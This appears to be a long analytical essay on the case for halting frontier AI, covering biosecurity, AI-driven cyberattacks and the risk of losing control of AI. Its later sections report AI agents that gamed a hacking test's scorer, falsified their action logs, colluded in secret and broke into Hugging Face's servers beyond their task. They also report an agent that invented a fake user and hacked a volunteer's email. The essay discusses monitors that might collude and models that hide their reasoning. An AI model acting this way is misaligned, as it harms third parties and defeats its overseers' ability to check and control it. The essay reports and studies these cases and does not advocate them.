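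Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are the hardest to control. Users can retrain them to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't see what those users are doing or ban them. Anthropic found that training a model on a stronger model's answers can make it better at dangerous biology, even if few of those answers were about biology, and that the stronger model's safeguards don't carry over.

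A halt would be more effective than filters in one respect, since it would keep future open-weight models from becoming more capable. But it wouldn't recall the models people already have.

### Designing a medicine takes less time than testing it

AI's most visible progress on defence has been in designing proteins, which include antibodies and the active parts of many vaccines. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code.

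The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports the laboratory results in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. OpenAI's models did better at altering existing antibodies. In one test, 128 of 182 redesigned miniature antibodies attached to their targets. In another, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines did.

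A success rate of 11 per cent is useful, because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates. But the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19 per cent. A newer, unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7 per cent in a computer test, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, though laboratories haven't yet tested those designs. For now, a limit on frontier AI that exempted specialised tools would hinder protein designers fairly little. It would hinder them more if general models became much better than specialised ones.

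A protein that attaches to its target is also a long way from being a medicine. Researchers still have to test whether it stops the disease and whether it is safe, and then someone has to manufacture it. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public, so an AI that produced the design instantly would have saved two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months after the design was settled.

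AI could shorten the rest of the process by picking candidates that are less likely to fail, finding suitable volunteers for trials, or solving problems in factories. It could also help scientists design vaccines before an outbreak starts. But doctors still need to monitor volunteers for weeks or months, and better software can't make up for a country's shortage of factories.

Attackers have slow steps too, as the novices in the laboratory found. But attackers can take their time in secret, as Bengio pointed out, whereas defenders start only when somebody notices the disease. After 20 weeks, an epidemic that began with ten cases a week and doubled weekly would be causing about ten million new cases a week. A vaccine that takes eleven months would come far too late to stop the first wave.

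### Finding an outbreak and screening DNA orders

Early detection is valuable because growth is so fast. In the same example, noticing the epidemic three weeks sooner means facing an eighth as many cases. Laboratories can look for genetic material from pathogens in sewage, often before many patients have seen a doctor. AI can help by picking out sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common, but only where someone collects the samples.

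Another defence is to stop attackers from getting what they need. Biologists often order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check the orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked with four such companies to test whether these checks catch proteins of concern that AI has redesigned. Thousands of the redesigned versions got past the screening software.

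The researchers kept the problem quiet while they fixed it. According to Microsoft, whose chief scientific officer led the project, they spent ten months on the work and distributed a patch to DNA companies around the world. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the patched software still missed a small fraction of the redesigned versions.

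This example is encouraging because defenders found the weakness first and repaired most of it. But it is unusually favourable to them, because companies can install a software update in a day, without clinical trials. Screening also protects people only if every supplier does it, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Both the threat and the repair came from specialised software, so a limit on frontier AI would not have prevented either.

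### Protections that don't need better AI

Some of the most useful defences against a pandemic are decades old. A good mask or air filter catches particles whatever they contain, so it works against an airborne disease nobody has seen before. It also works on the first day of an outbreak, if people already have one.

Together, these cheap measures can end an epidemic even if none of them is perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. The epidemic shrinks once that number falls below one. To use invented percentages, if masks cut transmission by half and cleaner indoor air cut what was left by 40 per cent, each infected person would infect 0.9 others on average, and the epidemic would slowly die out. Either measure alone would leave the number well above one.

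| Protection | What more capable AI could add | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, air filters and stockpiles | Very little | Money, factories, storage and installation |
| Sewage monitoring | Earlier recognition of unfamiliar pathogens | Regular sampling and laboratories |
| Screening of DNA orders | Better recognition of redesigned sequences | Cooperation from every supplier |
| Vaccines and antibodies | Faster design and fewer failed candidates | Trials, factories and distribution |

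A halt would cause no loss in the first row and little in the next two, where existing software already does a good deal. The main loss would be in vaccines and treatments, and it would grow with the length of the halt. A pause of a few months would hardly matter, but a fifty-year ban might deprive people of vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses.

In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) says governments should prepare for pandemics now because he expects AI to make them more likely. He compares AI to a tutor at your side while you repair a washing machine, who is far more helpful than a manual. He accepts that AI will speed up vaccine research too, but "faster science does not automatically mean faster defense", because somebody still has to turn discoveries into medicines and deliver them.

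He recommends sewage monitoring, libraries of vaccines developed in advance, and plans for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. He also wants a dedicated pandemic fund, prediction markets, and temporary partnerships with industry, like the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. He chose these measures partly because he doesn't trust politicians to act quickly in a crisis. A vaccine library is still there when the government changes, and public monitoring data make an outbreak hard to ignore.

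Tabarrok says none of this is very expensive. If he is right, the main thing missing is political attention, which more capable AI won't necessarily provide.

### A century of biology in ten years

Some opponents of faster AI have a broader objection, which would apply even if every model refused to help attackers. Nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but biologists might learn how in the next hundred years. If AI does a hundred years of research in ten, that knowledge would arrive in the 2030s. It would come from ordinary medical research, and a human scientist could then use it without an AI's help. Governments would have a tenth of the time to notice the danger and respond.

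On this view, a favourable offence-defence balance isn't much comfort, because good defences can make a catastrophe less likely but can't return the risk to what it was before anyone knew how to cause one.

The reply is that the knowledge will arrive eventually, and people will be safer if they have strong defensive tools when it does. Faster research would also bring those tools sooner. This is the Trammell-Aschenbrenner argument, that moving faster means spending less time in the dangerous stage, applied to biology.

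A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a weapon needs $D$ years of research at today's pace, while the defence against it needs $S$ years of research and then $B$ years to build and install. If AI makes research $v$ times as fast but building takes as long as before, people are exposed for

$$W=\frac{S-D}{v}+B$$

years, or not at all if the answer is negative.

Suppose the weapon needs 100 years of research at today's pace, and the defence needs 120 but takes no time to build. People are then exposed for 20 years. If research goes ten times as fast, they are exposed for only two, so in this case the optimists are right. Suppose instead that the defence needs 50 years of research and then 40 years to build. At today's pace, it is ready ten years before the weapon. If research goes ten times as fast but building does not speed up, the weapon is possible after ten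 years and the defence is ready after 45, which leaves people exposed for 35 years.

Faster research helps if the defence needs more new science than the weapon does, and it can do harm if the defence needs less. A vaccine against every virus in a large family may well need a lot of new science. Masks, filters and sewage monitoring need hardly any, and they would benefit most from more time. AI could change the result by also speeding up construction and regulation, but so far there is much less evidence of that than of faster research.

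If frontier AI were halted, scientists would continue biological research with the tools they already have, so dangerous knowledge would still accumulate, though more slowly. The extra years would be valuable if governments used them to install air filters and stockpile supplies. Otherwise, the halt would delay the danger without improving the poor defences against it.

A superintelligence could plausibly reduce biological risk greatly through better vaccines and quicker detection. Ending the risk for good, as some optimists hope, would be harder, because any group with a laboratory and enough knowledge could still attempt an attack. To prevent this, the AI or the people in charge of it would probably need the power to monitor every laboratory in the world and stop dangerous work, and everyone else would then depend on how they used that power.

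## Cyberattacks in 2026: AI that finds flaws for both sides

Computer security is the one field where AI already visibly helps both attackers and defenders on a large scale. Both sides look for flaws in software. Attackers keep the flaws they find secret and use them to break in, while defenders write repairs, called patches, and send them to everyone who uses the program. Unlike a vaccine, a patch costs almost nothing to copy, so a head start should help defenders more here than in biology.

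### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it first to organisations whose software or services many others rely on, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had a model as good. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote the same day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, that the restriction sounded necessary.

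By 22 May, according to the first results in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several said they were finding them over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

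Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62 per cent were real and serious, which suggests about 3,900 in all. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

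That count was early, and it left out some fixes that maintainers hadn't announced. But the maintainers were also overloaded. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code did better, using another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. When Anthropic later expanded the programme, it planned to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

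In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview had proved AI models were now tools of national strategic importance. He wanted governments to be able to block the release of models that failed safety tests. Amodei has an interest in describing his company's product as powerful, but AISI's tests support him. AISI said that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, represented some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

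### The attacks of autumn 2026

Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks as late as September. But on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated hacking software with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

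Artex drew most of the attention. It is one of several programs originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. Martin adds that it was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the FBI named no victims or culprits. The American cybersecurity agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving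 automated AI tools.

None of these reports shows how much damage AI added. The British evidence is the most informative about what AI changed. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools could do only what a typical attacker could already do. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC said that good security practice, which mostly means routine work such as installing updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login, could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The automated attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be harder to spot.

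A frontier model used by Microsoft or Google does little for a hospital that never installs their patches. The autumn's trouble also didn't require a model as good as Mythos Preview.

Computer systems also fail without being attacked. According to Skinner, outages in November hit Microsoft platforms and American federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, and officials blamed technical problems for most of the disruption. A hurried repair can cause such a failure.

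Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that AI helps attackers more for now, partly because their software can detect at once whether a break-in worked and a failed attempt does them little harm. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and they work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each change, which limits how much of the work AI can do.

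### How long the head start lasts

Defenders gain from AI if they get the stronger model first and finish their repairs before attackers get one as good. Their head start depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the strongest models.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the gap in October for the research group Epoch AI. Three other comparisons give somewhat different answers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used short hacking problems and long simulated attacks. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, assessed the same model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked at general ability instead of hacking.

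| Comparison | Best open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, short problems | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lead was shrinking by the summer. In June, Uren (2026) concluded too early, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos Preview pointless. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's scale of hacking ability in April, and six months later the best open-weight model had reached only 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The newest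 closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, but they suggest that the staged release gave defenders at least half a year.

A six-month lead is enough time to repair a single flaw. By the industry's usual convention, the finder gives the software's maker up to 90 days to write a patch, then gives users about 45 days to install it before publishing the details. That comes to about four and a half months, so a four-month lead would leave users exposed for about two weeks.

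The number of flaws makes repair difficult. Maintainers would have to fix 600 a month to repair the estimated 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software within six and a half months, and by late May they had fixed 75 in total. They have since shown that they can work much faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than 1,000 flaws of all kinds in one autumn month.

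A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues tested this on Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026). Firefox's security fixes become public before the updated browser reaches users, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Once a fix is public, the six-month lead no longer protects anybody, and safety depends on how many days users take to update.

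Open-weight models also help defenders. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its model had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws, but it completed only 130 attack-building tasks in a timed test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. This combination suits defenders fairly well, because they need to find flaws but rarely need to build a complete attack.

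### What a halt would do to each side

A halt by every developer in the world at once would freeze the best tools of both attackers and defenders, leaving the gap between them roughly as it is. Attackers would keep their open-weight models and could write better hacking software around them, as they did this autumn.

A halt that stopped only the leading companies would be worse for defenders. At the recent pace, open-weight developers would catch up with the halted companies in six or seven months, ending the defenders' lead. There was a hint of this in August, when some American companies were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But slowing a release has the opposite effect to stopping development. Anthropic created a lead for defenders by giving them Mythos Preview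 while keeping it from the public, which it could not have done if it had never built the model.

This is good evidence that a halt could backfire if some developers ignored it, but much weaker evidence against a halt that everyone observed. A model of fixed ability can find only so many flaws in a given program. Defenders could use the frozen models to find and repair those flaws, and to check new programs before releasing them. After a few years, attackers with the same models would have far fewer ways in. Defenders would have to do the work, though, and many organisations had neglected known weaknesses for years before AI arrived.

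Rapid progress keeps interrupting that work, because each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed. Suppose that a new generation of models exposes $N$ serious flaws, that maintainers repair $r$ a month, and that generations arrive $G$ months apart. The backlog grows whenever

$$N>rG.$$

If each generation of models finds 3,900 new flaws and maintainers repair 600 a month, they need six and a half months to catch up. If a new generation arrives every four months, they fall behind by 1,500 flaws each time. After a year the backlog is 4,500, and clearing it would take a seven-and-a-half-month pause. Only the 3,900 comes from real data. Future models may also find fewer new flaws as the easy ones run out. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects the rise in discovered flaws to level off, but only after a long time.

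So far there is little sign of that. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which the designers had planted no flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many organisations can't test an update that quickly, let alone install it safely.

The optimists' best answer is that AI will speed up repairs too. If it doubled them to 1,200 a month in the example, maintainers could handle 4,800 flaws every four months and the backlog would disappear. Britain is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, thinks the long-term effect of AI that finds flaws could be positive if software suppliers use it, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief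 warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. Anthropic hopes important software will become much harder to break into, but accepts that the period before then brings new risks.

Whether faster progress helps defenders therefore depends on whether AI can speed up repairing flaws and installing the fixes as much as it speeds up finding the flaws. It sometimes can, as companies that patch their own code with AI have shown. But Chismon says nobody has yet made automatic defences safe enough to run without a person checking them. Until somebody does, slower progress would probably help defenders, if open-weight developers slowed down too.

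### How far the lesson carries over to biology

Programmers can usually remove a flaw once they find it, but biologists who discover how a virus could become more dangerous can't remove the weakness from eight billion human bodies. The discovery may still lead to a vaccine, but the Covid vaccine took eleven months to go from design to authorisation, which is longer than any of the leads in the table.

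Giving the strongest biological models to trusted defenders first would therefore achieve less than Project Glasswing did, unless the defenders used the time for protections that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Amodei similarly concedes in a footnote to his essay that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and the catastrophe could be much worse.

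Biology is safer than hacking in one respect. A hacker can test an attack within seconds and try again, whereas a would-be bioterrorist has to grow things in a laboratory, which most novices using AI failed to do. AI has therefore helped hackers sooner and more visibly than it has helped anyone make a pathogen. The size of the lead may also differ between the two fields, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

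The closest biological equivalent of a patch is an update to the software that screens DNA orders, and defenders did get ahead there. The experience of 2026 is discouraging for protections that require factories and clinical trials, because even in computing, where copying a fix is free, people couldn't keep up with the flaws being discovered.

### Could a cyberattack end civilisation?

In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC says it expects Britain to face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could kill people by cutting off electricity, water or hospital care. But human extinction by cyberattack alone is very hard to imagine. If computers failed everywhere, the human population, its farmland and its knowledge would remain, and many people already live with little electricity.

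A civilisational catastrophe is easier to imagine, but it would require power and supply systems to fail in many countries at once, for long enough that food and clean water ran out. Engineers can usually restore software from backups within days or weeks, but replacing a damaged large transformer can take more than a year. The attackers would also have to want this result, and criminals need victims who can pay, while most governments depend on the same world economy as their enemies. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much. That forecast is less reassuring about an AI that attacks computers unprompted.

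Ord's table has no line for cyberattacks, and they probably add little to existential risk directly. By the break-even rule, even perfect protection against hackers would therefore justify accepting very little existential risk from AI. The larger danger is that a cyberattack could make another disaster more likely or harder to survive, for example by causing a false alarm in a nuclear warning system or shutting down hospitals during a pandemic.

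Stealing the weights of an unreleased frontier model could also defeat a staged release, because the thief would immediately have the defenders' best tool without its safeguards. Amodei wants the law to require AI companies to protect their models against such theft. A government enforcing a halt would need the same protection for every powerful model that already exists.

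## The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and the risk of losing control of AI

A few months before people used AI to break into computers in the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, AI agents broke into a company's servers without anybody asking them to. That earlier incident is directly relevant to the claim that AI itself is the greatest danger, and investigators have published unusually full accounts of it.

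### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which could use programs and take many steps on their own. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. It had left off many of the safeguards on its public products because it wanted to see what the models could do. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of what followed.

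Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw in question gave no way to retrieve the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Nearly all the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a message where other agents could find it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag without doing the task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how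 they got the flag, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

The agents organised themselves to do this. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks, and others gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. Some developed a way to falsify the record of their actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though all were small trials of the method.

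The agents then targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They got into its servers on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had written in their reasoning that this was outside their task or wrong. One agent stopped because it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from copying private data. But of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

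### The damage and the discovery

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets, one database and some internal passwords and keys among the things they reached. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it sent to users.

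Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut the agents off on 13 July. Many of them had stopped the day before, when their test runs ended, but METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July. By then the agents had also taken full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company began stopping the tests, identified their connection to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and made this public on 21 July.

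OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and one team at OpenAI saw some of this at the time. But the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI also had software that reads what a model writes while it reasons and flags suspicious plans, but wasn't using it on these tests. A later check showed that the software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

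OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its newest models, delayed the release of one, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

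Similar incidents have happened elsewhere. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that, in one test by AISI, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site for programmers. When the volunteer in charge of the project blocked it, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into the volunteer's email.

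### How people could lose control

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, described the Claude test in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He, Bengio, and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about how likely a disaster is, but they have similar reasons for expecting one.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that training rewards an AI for scoring well, which it can learn to do in ways its developers didn't want. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants. People came to enjoy sweet food and sex, and then invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used the comparison to explain why chatbots that seem helpful don't reassure him.

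The July incident supports this part of the argument well. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model, and that the training had rewarded it. Bengio has long warned that a powerful AI might seize control of its reward instead of earning it, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking it back. The agents' biggest projects before the attack were attempts to fool or tamper with the scorer.

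The problem gets harder as AI becomes more capable, because people understand less of what it does. Developers depend on tests, but Christiano warned that AI systems can detect tests and change their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. People might not be able to give useful guidance even to an AI that sought it. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, compares an AI seeking such guidance to a person asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

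AI systems could also soon do most of the work of building their successors. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He thinks people would quite likely lose control at some point during such rapid progress. Each generation of AI could pass its faults to the next, and people would have less time to find them. AI might also keep improving past human level. According to a comment on the essay *The Problem*, once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually can't keep up for more than a few years.

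Finally, an AI takeover might leave no second chance. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks an AI could recruit human allies and make it unclear whether AI, a company or the government was causing the trouble. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely result of rushing is an AI that uses up the Earth's resources for its own ends and wipes out humanity in the process.

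The claims about training and testing have good evidence behind them, because people have seen both problems occur. The claims about rapid self-improvement and permanent defeat are still forecasts. Suppose the argument needs four things to be true. If each has an 80 per cent chance, given that the ones before it are true, the chance of disaster is 41 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 6 per cent. So two people can find every step plausible and still disagree greatly about the danger.

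### What the experts' numbers mean

Three specialists gave estimates in the autumn of 2026.

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No end date | About 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover, if development continues at full speed | Three years | About 50% |
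| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |

Irving was chief scientist of AISI and now holds that post at Resolution, an AI safety non-profit. In the TIME article *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says he isn't claiming precision. He means that several basic debates about AI safety are unresolved, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them in time. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't support 50 per cent over 5 or 95.

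He also thinks an AI could use four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning together with other agents. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he says companies deliberately train very similar skills. In a June interview with Tom Reed, he said the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

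Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave his figure after a colleague resigned over similar fears, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers current risks low. Hubinger had explained his concern a year earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under his forum name, evhub (2025). He wrote there that if he had to choose between the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, and those of an average human, it would be close but he would probably pick Claude's. So his estimate is about AI systems that don't exist yet, and the good behaviour of today's models doesn't answer it.

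Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, opened his lectures by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, which would make the actual risk lower. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had become more worried partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

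Averaging these figures would be misleading because they describe different events over different periods, and a takeover might leave most people alive. The three men also aren't independent sources or a random sample of experts. They all chose to work on AI safety, and Irving and Christiano used to work at OpenAI. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave far lower figures.

Waiting won't settle the disagreement quickly either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of a takeover within a year and another gives 0.1 per cent, and you think they are equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a takeover, the odds in favour of the second forecaster rise to only about 53 to 47, because both thought a safe year was likely.

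But a decision may not need a precise number. On Ord's figures, dangers other than AI add a little under 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. Suppose a successful superintelligence would end all of them, and you care only about humanity's survival. If AI's own risk is 50 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by about a thousandth of its size. If the risk is 10 per cent, the cut has to be a little under a hundredth, and if the risk is 1 per cent, about a tenth. The case for spending an extra year on safety is therefore much the same whether Irving or Hubinger is right, as long as safety research achieves something, but it is much weaker for someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent.

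The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who says he doesn't know how worried to be, considers a similar argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He notes that reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives on average. This is a good reason to study the problem but a weaker reason to support any particular policy, since nobody can tell whether a policy would lower the risk by 0.1 per cent or raise it by as much.

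### Was the incident a small accident?

On a more relaxed reading of the July incident, badly supervised software cheated on a test and a company with good security caught it. The stolen data mostly concerned other tests, and OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. The agents weren't trying to gain power for its own sake. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of METR's report that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They falsified records to fool an automated scorer.

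Those points are true, and they make the incident poor evidence that an AI would set out to destroy humanity. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI needs to hate anyone to kill people. They expect deaths as a side effect of whatever it is trying to do, and the harm to Hugging Face was also a side effect. That harm stayed small partly because the agents' goal was trivial. OpenAI deserves little credit for containing it, since its alarm went off six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

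OpenAI's later experiments are more encouraging. Using the instructions and controls from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. That suggests ordinary precautions would probably have prevented this incident. Still, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

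In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) offer a broader version of the relaxed view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. The comparison fits much of what went wrong in July, such as weak isolation and warnings that didn't reach the right people, but it fits less well with hundreds of agents assigning each other work that no human had requested.

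Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what goals such a system would have. He expects AI that learns from human culture and works alongside people to absorb many of their values. The transcripts partly support him, since many agents recognised that the attack was wrong, in much the same terms a person would use. But most of them carried on, so absorbing human values may not be enough.

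### Can AI systems guard each other?

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026) thinks a dangerous AI would have to hide its plans from other AI systems for a long time, as a cancer has to evade the body's defences. He wants cautious companies to stay ahead so that they can afford to spend more on monitoring.

OpenAI's monitoring software supports his view, because it would have caught the agents in time. METR also needed AI to search more than a thousand very long transcripts. So AI monitors help, at least with today's models.

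But AI systems meant to check each other may work together instead. In July, agents that were supposed to be isolated found each other and cooperated, even when their tasks differed. A monitor built from a similar model might be open to the same persuasion. Decker admits that people can't prove the monitors aren't colluding with the systems they watch.

The software also worked because the agents wrote down their plans. They tried to disguise their actions but seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. A model that hid its reasoning would be much harder to catch, and Irving says the most capable models can increasingly do this.

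### Is there time to wait?

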